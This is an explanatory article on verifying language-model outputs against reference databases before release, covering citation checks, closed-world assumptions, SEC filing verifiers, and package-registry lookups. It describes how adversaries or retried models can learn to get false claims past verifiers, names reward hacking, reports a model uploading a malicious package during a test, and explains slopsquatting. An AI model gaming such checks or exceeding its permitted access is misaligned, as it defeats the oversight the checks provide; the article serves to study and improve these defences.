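# Checking AI outputs against external reference databases before release, and where the check fails

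## How a database check decides what an AI may release

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write by producing likely text, which can be false. A draft may name a software package or cite a court case that does not exist, or give a revenue figure that differs from the one in the company's accounts. One remedy is to compare the draft with an outside source and release it only if the source confirms what it says.

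The *reference* is the outside source, such as a package registry, an index of scholarly papers or a company's filings with a regulator. Some papers call it the oracle. The *verifier* is the procedure that picks claims out of the draft, looks them up and returns a verdict, and the *release gate* is the rule that acts on the verdict. These parts can fail separately. The verifier may look up the wrong name in an accurate registry, or it may work correctly and still pass on the registry's mistakes.

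Companies have a practical reason to want such gates. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for false information about bereavement fares that its chatbot had given a customer. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) cites the case among its reasons for checking a model's claims mechanically. A gate also lets users rely on a registry and the code that compares claims with it, rather than on the model alone. People can inspect the registry, find out who maintains it and read the code, whereas nobody can yet read through a large model and see why it produced a given sentence.

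### From draft to release

The model first writes its draft without interference from the gate. The verifier then has to convert the prose into items it can look up, usually *atomic claims*, each of which is a single checkable statement. "Revenue rose to $4.2 billion in 2025, a third record year" contains at least three: the figure, the rise and the record. Some systems use a second model to split the text into claims, while others require the drafting model to declare its claims in a fixed form as it writes.

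VERITYGATE checks claims that a language model declares when it explains a choice of credit cards. An optimisation program picks one to three cards to suit a user's spending. The model explains the choice in prose and must also list its claims, each with the evidence entries, names and numbers it rests on. Ordinary code then checks that the evidence entry exists in the program's output, that every name is on a list of allowed names, that every number matches one in the output character for character, and that the evidence is of the right type (a claim that one card beats another must cite a record of which card won that category). Only claims that pass all four checks reach the user. In one of Gupta's illustrations, the model claims that one card beats a rival on dining by $691.60. The amount was in the output, but the rival's name was not on the list, so the verifier rejected the claim and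 sent the reason back to the model for one attempt at repair.

A verifier like this can refuse a correct output (a *false rejection*) or confirm a wrong one (a *false acceptance*). VERITYGATE rejected 2400.0 where the record had 2400.00, and mismatches like this were the main reason it rejected four items whose values all three human raters had accepted. The risk of false acceptance comes from extraction, because the code checks only the declared fields and misses any figure that the model puts in its prose but leaves off the list.

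Rejection counts are therefore a poor guide to how often a model is wrong. Before repair, the code rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. But after one round of repair, all 841 of Sonnet's remaining failures broke the rule about evidence types, and only one also had a number out of place.

Gates differ in what they do with a verdict. Gupta's gate removes the claims that fail and releases the rest. *LabourCrew* (2026), a system for questions of labour law, can release all, part or none of a draft opinion. Some verifiers, such as VeriFin, which checks financial figures against company filings, also have a third verdict, *abstention*, for claims the reference cannot settle.

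ABDA-NL, a system for exploring disputes through formal argument (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026), has a small but complete version of such a check. One of its scenarios is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a lawsuit over who owned a baseball. The reference material for that case is four documents: the judgment, a law review article, the Wikipedia entry and a short blog commentary. When a user asks a question, the system selects passages from all four and tells the model to quote word for word and cite the file. Before the answer appears, the server checks every citation against the documents and every quotation against the passages it supplied. A draft that fails goes back to the model once, with a description of the problem. If the second draft also fails, the user gets a short notice instead of an answer.

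The check guarantees only that the quoted words are in the file. It does not verify the model's own sentences around the quotation or whether the blog commentary got the case right. Bowers and colleagues limit the damage by keeping the documents out of the legal reasoning. A separate program determines which conclusions hold, using rules and facts that a person has approved, so a misleading passage can spoil an explanation but cannot change a result.

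### Existence, match, support and truth

Suppose a draft cites a 2019 trial by Okafor as showing that a drug halves relapses. A lookup might establish that the paper exists, that its year, title and journal match the citation, or that the paper, read properly, reports that relapses halved. Someone might also want it to establish that the drug really does halve relapses. People call a citation "verified" after any of these tests, but passing one is little evidence that it would pass the next.

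Ordinary code can check existence and match. Checking support requires reading, which in practice is usually done by a second language model, and this brings back a little of the unreliability that the gate was meant to remove. The second model need not be large, though. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that small models trained only to judge whether one text follows from another matched or beat large general-purpose models at scoring claims, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

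In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured whether the links in AI-written reports work, whether the cited pages are relevant, and whether they support the claims. They had fourteen models research questions on the web and write reports with citations, then fetched every cited page. For the frontier models, at least 94% of the links opened and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but the page supported the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. GPT-5.4 had no dead links and a support rate of 47.7%. When the team raised the limit on its searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% while working links and relevance stayed above 92%, so a check that tested only whether links open would have passed nearly all of these citations.

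The percentages will become outdated, since newer models have already replaced most of those tested. The scoring was also somewhat harsh, because the judge, itself a language model, failed a claim when the page left the matter uncertain as well as when the page contradicted it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out the opposite gap in benchmarks for research agents, which had tested whether a source supports a claim but not whether the cited URL exists.

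An answer can be supported by its source and still be false. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) showed this with GopherCite, a DeepMind model that answered questions with a quotation from a web page found through Google Search. Software forced the quotation to match the page exactly, and human raters judged whether it supported the answer. On a filtered set of factual questions, the best version gave a plausible and supported answer 80% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, 59.3% of the answers were rated plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were judged true and informative.

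When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them, and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both pages were real and both quotations were exact. Better raters would have caught these two errors, but Menick and colleagues describe a problem that would remain. If no page states that Red Bull does not make wings grow, a true answer has nothing to quote, so requiring support favours claims that people have written down. The model did well on the myth that humans use a tenth of their brains, because debunking articles exist. Restricting the search to trusted sites does not solve the problem either, because Wikipedia has errors and no approved list would cover every claim of interest.

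A complete check would trace each claim to its citation and then to the cited passage, and judge how reliable the source is. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found no benchmark that audits all of these steps.

### When the lookup finds nothing

A verifier that finds no entry has to decide what the absence means. The strictest policy is the *closed-world assumption*, under which whatever the reference does not contain counts as false. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gives the standard account and is better known as a book chapter (Reiter, 1978). In its example, an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, so one concludes that the flight does not make that trip. Nobody then needs to store all the routes the airline does not fly.

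The alternative, the open-world assumption, accepts only what follows from the entries. Reiter shows the difference with a table of four teachers and their students, in which two teachers have no entry for student B. If a user asks who does not teach B, a closed-world system returns those two teachers, while an open-world system returns no one because a missing entry doesn't prove that a teacher does not teach B.

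The closed-world answer is the useful one, but Reiter states that the rule "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". An airline has that knowledge about its own flights, but a citation index does not have it about scholarship. A reference's *coverage* is the share of the true statements in a domain that it contains. If an index holds 85% of the papers a model correctly cites, the check will falsely reject the other 15%, however good the matching.

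Reiter also found that the closed-world assumption can contradict the database itself. If a database records that one of two statements is true but not which, neither can be proved, so the assumption declares both false. This never happens with plain lists of facts, such as registries and indexes, where the problem with the assumption is incomplete coverage.

When a reference is complete, a check that assumes so can settle some claims that quotation cannot. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". A short passage is unlikely to support that claim, but a full list of presidents and their occupations settles it because the list leaves nobody out.

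Most reference databases are only partly complete. In *On the Local Closed-World Assumption of Data-Sources*, Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues observe that a source often has complete knowledge of only part of its domain, and they work out how to treat missing items as false in that part alone. This suggests that a release gate should reject a missing item inside the complete part and abstain outside it. Using an airline's database, for example, the gate could reject an unlisted flight by that airline but would have to abstain on another carrier's. The verifier then needs a record of where the complete part ends, and somebody has to maintain it.

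### What a gate does to the error rate

How much a gate helps depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are correct before any check, *a* the rate at which correct drafts pass, and *b* the rate at which false drafts pass. The share of released outputs that are false is then

$$\frac{(1-p)\,b}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

The numerator counts false drafts that get through, and the denominator counts everything that gets through. Take a good model with *p* = 0.95 and a good verifier with *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.05, and run 10,000 drafts:

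| | Released | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 8,550 | 950 | 9,500 |
| False drafts | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| All drafts | 8,575 | 1,425 | 10,000 |

The gate reduces the share of false outputs from 5% to about 0.3% (25 of the 8,575 released). It also withholds about 14% of drafts, and two thirds of those are correct. Because the model rarely makes errors, even a modest rate of false rejection withholds more correct drafts than false ones.

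The same calculation is simpler in odds. The gate multiplies the odds that an output is false by *b*/*a*, here 1/18, so odds of 1 to 19 become 1 to 342. A verifier that passes true and false drafts at the same rate changes only the amount released. The result also depends on the model. If the model is right half the time, 5.3% of what the same gate releases is false, slightly worse than the better model's 5% with no gate.

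Chen and colleagues measure both rates for single claims. Their "power" corresponds to *a* and their false positive rate to *b*. They also warn that a gate can approach a perfect score by releasing nothing, because an empty answer counts as factual by convention. To account for this, they report how often at least one claim survives the check.

Engineers can set the cutoff by rule instead of by feel. In *LabourCrew* every claim gets a trust score, and the gate accepts claims that score at least τ. To choose τ, the developers take *n* claims with known answers, compute the rate of false acceptances R̂(τ) at each candidate cutoff, and pick the smallest one for which

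$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where α is the error rate they will tolerate. The expected rate of false acceptances on future claims then stays at or below α. The extra 1/(*n*+1) is a penalty for having seen only a finite sample. With α at 5% it demands at least 19 test claims even if the verifier makes no mistake on any of them. If no cutoff qualifies, the gate rejects everything. All of this rests on one condition, that future claims are *exchangeable* with the test claims, which roughly means that they come from the same mix.

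### Someone who chooses the claim

That condition fails when somebody is trying to get a falsehood through, because *b* is an average over false claims. Suppose the verifier always catches the same 95% of false claims and always passes the other 5%, perhaps because those repeat an error in the reference itself. On a random sample of false claims, *b* is 0.05, but for someone who knows which claims the verifier passes and submits only those, it is 1. If all the false drafts in the worked example were of that kind, 5.5% of released outputs would be false. This is more than with no gate, because the gate would still withhold correct drafts but no false ones.

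Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment, replacing some of the true claims in their test material with falsehoods that a model had written to resemble its own typical errors. The share of outputs free of false claims dropped well below the promised level. Adding enough such falsehoods to the calibration data restored that level, but many more outputs then came back empty. Calibrating for too few falsehoods still left the share below the promised level, so a defender would need to know roughly how many to expect.

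Ye, Pan and Li (2026) explain in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that a single cutoff gives too little protection on hard questions and more than enough on easy ones. An exact guarantee for every individual question would leave no weak spots, but earlier theorems show that a finite sample cannot provide one without added assumptions. Their method instead adapts the cutoff to measured features of the question, such as its difficulty. This improves protection in ordinary use but helps less against an attacker, who can look for a weakness that the chosen features do not describe.

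Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If every false draft had an independent 5% chance of passing, 14 tries would give better than even odds that one gets through. ABDA-NL and VERITYGATE both send failed drafts back with the reason for the failure. This helps the model fix honest mistakes, but it also shows what to change in a false draft to get it past the check, so it may be better to stop after one retry. Training a model against the check involves millions of attempts and can end in *reward hacking*, where the model's score rises but the accuracy it was supposed to measure does not.

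### Truthfulness standards, proofs and lookups

In AI safety the idea goes back at least to Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021). *Truthful AI* proposed holding AI systems to a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. One technical route it discussed was having a system retrieve facts from reliable sources instead of generating them from memory. The paper pointed out that truthfulness would then depend largely on how well people build those sources, and suggested that splitting up the task like this could be useful.

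Any such standard needs a body or procedure to decide what is likely false, and much of the paper is about how that body or procedure could fail. Interested parties might get sympathetic judges appointed in a politically contested area. Later rulings would then rely on the early ones, or on AI systems that the same body had approved, and the original bias could persist for a long time. Evans and colleagues also feared that the accepted view could gradually become fixed without anyone trying to bias the process.

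As remedies, they propose letting AI systems voice almost any view with a suitable caveat, basing rulings on evidence rather than precedent, keeping many judgements provisional, and perhaps having several judging bodies or a decentralised one modelled on Wikipedia. They concede that having more bodies also makes it more likely that someone will capture one of them.

A release gate is cruder than anything in that proposal because it has no natural way to let through a disagreement with caveats attached. It blocks a draft that contradicts the reference, even when the draft is right and the entry is out of date. Whoever controls the reference therefore controls what the system can assert in the domain the reference covers, so the worry about capture applies with some force to registries and indexes whose maintainers never sought that control.

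*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much stronger kind of assurance, with three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification that defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier that must supply a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper grades verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, a standard set of tests is level 2, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read and check is level 10. A database gate whose *a* and *b* come from a test sample would sit near the bottom of this scale. The paper argues against relying on tests because an adversary may be better than the testers at finding the bad input, which is also why the average *b* is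 inadequate.

Both designs have the advantage that a simple program can check the output of a complicated one. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it, so nobody has to understand or trust the system that produced it. A database lookup also works the same way regardless of what produced the draft.

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from stated premises in every case they cover, including cases an attacker picks, while a lookup shows only that a claim agrees with a record somebody made. In Reiter's logic, an ordinary database answer is also a proof, with the entries as its hypotheses. The deduction is usually trivial and sound, but it works equally well from false entries, so it doesn't show that the entries are true. Closed-world answers are weaker still because they rest on the failure to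 find a proof. A single new entry can overturn them, whereas new premises never invalidate an ordinary proof.

A proof about the physical world, like a database check, depends on its premises. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, that lower bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps. But the builders of a world model write down, publish and defend its assumptions, whereas a database check relies on whatever the database contains that day. Almost anyone can add to Wikipedia or a public package registry.

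## Financial figures checked against company filings

Company filings are much harder to tamper with. A company listed in the United States files its accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and outsiders cannot add to them. Its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify each quarterly and annual report, and the company must also submit the figures in machine-readable form. This makes filings an unusually good reference, and a release gate probably works best with VeriFin, a verifier that relies on them.

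The machine-readable form of a filing uses XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), which tags each number with a concept, a company, a period and a unit. Apple's income statement for fiscal 2025 shows 34,550. The tags identify this as Apple's research and development expense for that year in US dollars, so a program can look it up without interpreting the page.

### From question to verdict

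*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) takes a question and a language model's answer, which it treats as untrusted. Suppose the question is what Apple's operating expenses were in fiscal 2025, and the model's answer is $62,151 million. The verifier retrieves the relevant parts of the filing, and a planning step uses a language model to propose the concepts the question involves. The verifier then matches each concept to a tagged fact with the right period and unit. In this example, the two facts are research and development expense of $34,550 million and selling, general and administrative expense of $27,601 million.

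The formula has to come from a source other than the model's answer, because a model that misunderstands a metric may calculate correctly from the wrong formula. Hall and colleagues compiled a registry of 59 financial metrics, 17 arithmetic rules and 126 concepts, with definitions from accounting taxonomies, CFA Institute materials and one of their test sets. The registry holds only definitions, and the numbers come from the filing. For Apple, the formula is the sum of the two expenses.

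A constraint solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of mathematical conditions can all hold at once, then compares the result with the answer. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, adopt the same method. They require each input to equal the filed value, and they add two conditions:

$$\hat{v} = f(x_1, \dots, x_n), \qquad v - \tau \le \hat{v} \le v + \tau$$

where the *x*ᵢ are the inputs, *f* is the formula, *v̂* is the value it gives, *v* is the model's answer and τ is a small tolerance.

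The inputs 34,550 and 27,601 give *v̂* = 62,151, which equals the model's answer, so the verdict is Verified. If the model had given the total for fiscal 2024, the conditions would conflict and the verdict would be Violated, because the inputs must carry the fiscal 2025 tag. An answer of $62,151 thousand would also fail because it is a thousand times too small. When the verifier cannot establish a fact or formula it needs, it returns Abstain.

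Simple arithmetic is enough to check this sum, but the solver also identifies which conditions conflict. Hall and colleagues sent that information back to models whose answers had failed. The message can name the filed values and the relation between them, so the model has little left to work out. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 40.5% of its rejected answers after one such message, compared with 23.1% after a generic request to revise, although the two figures come from different sets of answers.

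A simpler verifier that checked only whether the number appears somewhere in the filing would miss many errors. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) put 540 questions about filings to agents based on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Between 67.5% and 81.8% of each agent's faulty claims had the right digits or sound arithmetic but referred to the wrong thing. When asked how many Take-Two Interactive shares the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. One firm in the group held 256, but the whole group held 2,854,645. Claude Opus 5.5 misread a table in dollars as being in thousands and reported $542 as $0.54 million.

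Rerunning the model's own calculation would not help much either. Guan and colleagues had a language model classify 190 wrong answers from financial agents by their earliest cause, and it attributed only two to errors in arithmetic, signs or accounting identities. In a more typical case, an agent had to work out how significant one segment of Caterpillar was. It divided the segment's revenue by total company revenue and got 19.1%, but the correct denominator was revenue from all reportable segments, which gives 17.5%. The agent had retrieved both denominators and did the division correctly.

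### What a clean record proves

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on three sets of questions. They built the largest, XBRLFiling, themselves: 600 questions that ask for subtotals in company accounts, with the subtotal removed from the excerpt and its components left in. They also selected 67 questions from FinanceBench and 403 from TAT-DQA, two existing collections. Six models supplied the answers. On XBRLFiling the results were as follows, with the wrong answers rejected worked out by subtraction:

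| Answer model | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 560 | 37 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 455 | 46 | 0 | 92 | 7 |
| Fin-o1-8B | 436 | 49 | 0 | 107 | 8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 304 | 63 | 0 | 231 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 50 | 0 | 460 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 73 | 0 | 482 | 10 |

VeriFin had no known false acceptances on the other two sets either. The alternatives did worse on most of the answers. On XBRLFiling, a language model acting as judge accepted 87 of Qwen3-30B's wrong answers, and two published verifiers, FinDVer and VerifierFC, accepted 34 and 27. The judge also accepted fewer correct answers than VeriFin, 166 against 304. Each method retrieved its own evidence, so some of the gap may come from differences in the evidence rather than in how the verifiers checked it. The gap almost disappears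 on GPT-5.5's XBRLFiling answers, where the judge accepted one wrong answer and the two published verifiers accepted none.

Zero observed errors does not mean an error rate of zero. Take Claude Haiku 4.5, whose wrong answers VeriFin rejected 92 times out of 92. If the true rate of false acceptance is *b* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no false acceptance in 92 is (1 − *b*)⁹². Setting this equal to 5% gives

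$$b = 1 - 0.05^{1/92} \approx 0.032$$

The test can rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates of accepting wrong answers above about 3.2%. A verifier that passed three in every hundred wrong answers could have produced the same clean record. The 501 correct answers do not count because they gave the verifier no opportunity to accept a wrong one. Dividing by all 600 questions would give a bound of 0.5%, which is far too optimistic.

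The test provides almost no information about *b* for GPT-5.5, because the model made only three errors on XBRLFiling. The gate accepted none of them, which is compatible with any false acceptance rate up to 63%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 wrong answers, and GPT-5.5 would have to answer some 600,000 questions to produce that many. A gate is therefore harder to test with a more accurate model, unless the testers write false answers themselves.

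Pooling the six models gives 1,375 wrong answers and a bound of about 0.2%, but these answers are not independent trials. All six models answered the same 600 questions, and a check that works for one question tends to reject every wrong answer to it.

Guan and colleagues ran their own verifier, FinVerify, on the same 600 answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. It rejected 94 of the 96 wrong numbers, abstained on one and accepted one. That is one false acceptance in 95 decisions, or about 1%, which is well within the range consistent with VeriFin's record. FinVerify also rejected only 17 correct answers, compared with 46 for VeriFin.

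### Why most mistakes are false rejections

VeriFin rejected 40 of GPT-5.5's 600 answers on XBRLFiling, and 37 of those 40 were correct. When a model makes few errors, most rejections tend to be mistaken. The check may still be useful if a person reviews the rejected answers, because 40 reviews are enough to find all three errors. Without a reviewer, the system would discard 37 correct answers to block three wrong ones.

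The verifier mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, because it calculates its own figure. When it uses the wrong year, its figure will differ from almost any answer, so it rejects the answer whether or not it is correct. Hall and colleagues found that VeriFin had compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with facts for 2026 and, in another case, had mistaken property and equipment net of depreciation for the gross amount. The verifier accepts a wrong answer only when it and the model arrive at the same wrong number.

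They can do so if they misread the filing in the same way. One of the XBRLFiling questions asks for the total current assets of Texas Instruments in fiscal 2025, and the answer under test was $8,946 million. In FinVerify a language model prepares the inputs for the check, and from the filing excerpt it reconstructed the same total:

3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102 = 8,946

Both had left out inventories, but the number passed the checks on source, date, units and arithmetic. The company's filing also lists the items that make up each total, and that list has a fifth item, inventories of $4,804 million, which brings the sum to $13,750 million. Guan and colleagues could reject the answer only because the company had filed the formula as well as the figures.

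Guan and colleagues make the language model quote the filing for each number and discard any quotation that does not appear in the filing. This stops the model from inventing evidence, but it can still attach the wrong period or unit to a genuine quotation. They did not measure how often that happens.

VeriFin's verdicts also seem to depend on more than the question and the filing. It accepted 560 of GPT-5.5's correct answers, so its calculation must have been right for at least 560 of the 600 questions. If nothing else mattered, it could have rejected at most 40 correct answers from any other model, yet it rejected 73 from Qwen2.5-7B. Perhaps it misinterpreted how the weaker model expressed its numbers, or the scoring was more lenient about rounding than the verifier. The planning step may also have varied between runs.

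### Structured records and selected questions

VeriFin's abstention rate depended heavily on the questions. It was at most 2.7% for any model on XBRLFiling, but ranged across models from 18% to 51% on FinanceBench and from 20% to 38% on TAT-DQA. False rejections were also more common on the latter two. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's correct answers on which VeriFin reached a decision, it rejected 9% on XBRLFiling, 18% on TAT-DQA and 24% on FinanceBench.

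XBRLFiling is the easiest of the three for this design because Hall and colleagues built its questions from the sums that companies declare in their filings, the kind of record the verifier needs. They also chose the other questions to suit the method, leaving out those that call only for qualitative interpretation and requiring each TAT-DQA question to have a matching SEC filing with usable tags and to pass an eligibility check before the test began. Nineteen of the registry's 59 metrics are specific to FinanceBench. These choices are reasonable for testing whether the mechanism works, but a bank that put VeriFin behind a general financial chatbot should expect many more abstentions.

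Most of FinVerify's ability to catch wrong numbers seems to come from the tags. Guan and colleagues also tested it on TAT-QA, where the evidence is only a table and some paragraphs, and it accepted 43 of 54 wrong numbers and rejected four. On FinQA, a similar set, it accepted 49 of 93 and rejected 25. The same model wrote the answers in all these tests. The questions differ, so the comparison with one false acceptance in 96 on XBRLFiling is rough, but the difference is too large for the questions alone to explain.

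Open-ended analysis is even harder to check, including when filing tables are available. In one set of 357 multi-step answers from financial agents, 190 were wrong. FinVerify accepted 90 of the 357, including 21 wrong ones, and rejected 65 of the 167 correct answers. These results probably overstate its accuracy, because Guan and colleagues designed its rules around the errors in the same 190 wrong answers.

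One problem is that a filing often does not settle what a question means. Zhu and colleagues needed 216 rules to derive the correct answers to their 540 questions. Only 22 came from an outside authority such as the SEC's instructions. The researchers chose the other 194 themselves, and other reasonable choices would have changed some of the answers. A verifier for such questions therefore checks outputs against its designers' conventions as well as the company's figures.

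### When the filing is wrong

A company can mistag a figure that is correct in the readable filing. The SEC's *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019) describes a company that reported its public float, the market value of the shares that insiders do not hold, as $800 million in the readable filing and $8 billion in the tagged data. A verifier that checked against the tags would accept $8 billion and reject the correct $800 million. XBRL US (2025), a body that supports the standard, relayed an SEC warning that the same kind of error had appeared in annual reports for fiscal 2024.

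*The float you can't check*, an analysis by the compliance software company Ideagen, found that 142 of 5,272 companies (2.7%) had tagged their public float with a scale or decimal error in at least one of two years. The true rate is probably higher, because the analysts could spot an error only when the result was absurd. All 83 corrections to current figures involved shifts of roughly a thousandfold or more, and a float 20% too high would have looked normal. Public float appears on the cover page, which auditors do not check, so the rate may well be lower in the financial statements.

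Software can catch some of these errors by comparing the tags with the printed text or by recalculating the totals. *FinAuditing* (2025), a benchmark for language models, includes a task of this kind, in which the model must give both the value a company reported and the value that its declared calculations imply. When the two differ, there is good reason for a gate to abstain.

Neither comparison helps when the company has made a mistake before filling in the form. On 11 March 2026 AeroVironment, an American maker of military drones, filed a quarterly report with a net loss of $156.6 million, the figure AeroVironment also gave in its results announcement. The company had miscalculated how much value its space business had lost. AeroVironment's *Form 10-Q/A*, the amended report, corrects the net loss to $243.8 million. In thousands of dollars, the two versions are:

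| Quarter to 31 January 2026 | Original | Restated |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before income taxes | 175,742 | 265,144 |
| Less income tax benefit | 19,486 | 21,616 |
| Plus loss from equity-method investments | 295 | 295 |
| Net loss | 156,551 | 243,823 |

Both columns add up, so a solver would not flag either. The two net losses have the same concept, company, period and unit, and differ only in the filing they come from. A gate using the original report would have confirmed the wrong loss and rejected the right one for more than three months, until AeroVironment disclosed the error on 22 June. The officers' certifications did not prevent the error, and management later concluded that the company's controls over this calculation had been inadequate.

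After a restatement, the right answer depends on what the user wants to know. Someone asking how much AeroVironment lost needs $243.8 million, while someone reconstructing what investors knew in April 2026 needs $156.6 million. For the second kind of question, FinVerify's verifier rejects any document published after the date the question specifies. This keeps later information out of the answer, but a superseded report still passes because it was published before that date.

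Always using the latest filing is not safe either. Zhu and colleagues point out that investment managers can amend their shareholding reports with a restatement, which replaces the earlier entries, or with an amendment for new holdings, which adds to them. If the latest filing only adds holdings, a verifier that checks nothing else would miss most of the portfolio. Corrections also leave old copies in circulation, as happens with retracted research papers. AeroVironment told investors to disregard its earlier reports and press releases on the quarter but said it would not amend any others. A gate's operator could store the filing's identifier with every figure the gate releases, then use it when an amendment arrives to find the answers that relied on the old version and tell the people who received them.

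## Software package names checked against public registries

A *package* is a bundle of reusable code, such as a library for drawing charts or reading PDF files, and a *registry* is a public catalogue from which programmers download packages by name. Anyone with an email address can add an entry to the main registries, whereas outsiders cannot add figures to a company's filings. PyPI, the main registry for Python, lists about 857,000 names, and npm, the main one for JavaScript, lists about 4.2 million. The command `pip install numpy` downloads whatever PyPI holds under the name `numpy` and installs it on the programmer's computer.

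A public registry lists every package people can install from it, so a lookup can catch package names that don't exist there. But it establishes only that a package exists, not that it does the job the model described or is safe to run. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a cybersecurity test that had internet access by mistake.

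### Invented names and slopsquatting

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, suggests two reasons why different models invent the same package names. Tutorials and forum posts often call a package by an informal name or by the name of one of its parts, and models trained on those pages repeat the mistake. Models also extend real naming patterns to packages that don't exist. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loads the nonexistent `@opentelemetry/auto` alongside a real package from the same family. About 170 real packages share that prefix, so the invented name looks normal.

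An invented package name usually causes only an error message when someone tries to install it. But if a stranger registers the name, the next person who follows the model's advice installs the stranger's code, and no error message exposes the mistake. According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term *slopsquatting* for this practice in April 2025. It is a variant of typosquatting, in which attackers register misspellings of popular names and wait for someone to mistype.

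*We Have a Package for You!* (2024) was the first large measurement of invented package names. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they recommended, and open models invented 21.7%. The models produced 205,474 distinct invented names and often repeated the same ones when asked again, which makes it easier for attackers to predict which names to register.

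### What "zero hallucinations" covers

One way to prevent invented package names is to check them as the model writes, as *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does. A language model writes in *tokens*, fragments of a few characters each, and at every step it gives each possible token a score that determines how likely it is to come next. If a token would lead to a name that is not on a list of real packages, PackMonitor sets its score to minus infinity, so the model cannot choose it.

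PackMonitor compiles the list of 706,618 PyPI names in advance into an automaton, a structure that records which characters may follow any partial name. If the list held only `numpy`, `numba` and `pandas`, a model that had written `num` could continue only towards `numpy` or `numba`, and it could end the name with a space or line break only after completing one of them. Compiling the full list takes about four seconds, and loading the automaton takes less than a tenth of a second.

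This restriction would make ordinary prose unreadable, so a parser tracks the output and applies the restriction only after `pip install` in a code block.

Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using programming requests that another model generated to provoke invented package names. PackMonitor reduced the share of recommended packages that were not on the list from between 3.3% and 8.4%, depending on the model, to zero, and added between 0.06 and 0.58 seconds to each response. Including relevant package names in the prompt helped much less, and at least 3.3% of every model's recommendations were still invented. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) also found this approach unreliable because it reduced inventions in only 18 of 32 combinations of model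 and programming language.

The hallucination count is zero by construction, because Liu and colleagues count a name as a hallucination if it is missing from the package list, and PackMonitor prevents the model from writing such names. The result shows that the software works as designed, but not that the models recommended the right packages. The guarantee covers names that follow `pip install` in chat answers, provided the list is correct and complete. The tests did not cover requirements files, which list the packages a project needs, or coding agents that install packages on their own. PackMonitor does not restrict package names in import statements, which it treats as ordinary code.

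The restriction may hide some mistakes. A separate verifier can reject an invented name, but under PackMonitor the model has to produce a name on the list, which may belong to an unrelated package. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. Scores on HumanEval, a standard coding test, stayed exactly the same, but its tasks are short functions in which PackMonitor almost never has to intervene.

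Djire and colleagues propose a measure that could detect bad substitutions. For each task, they collect real packages whose descriptions resemble that of the package the task was based on. They score a model on how many of its recommendations belong to this set and how much of the set it finds. An empty answer scores zero, so a defence cannot do well by suppressing recommendations. However, packages with similarly worded descriptions may not be interchangeable.

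### 199,840 answers from five models

Churilov repeated the 2024 study on newer models in April 2026, with the same 39,969 programming questions, about half from the forum Stack Overflow and half written by a language model. Five models answered each question once, apart from five missing answers, for a total of 199,840. A program then extracted package names from install commands and import statements and looked them up. The fourth version of the study, from November 2026, gives these rates:

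| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
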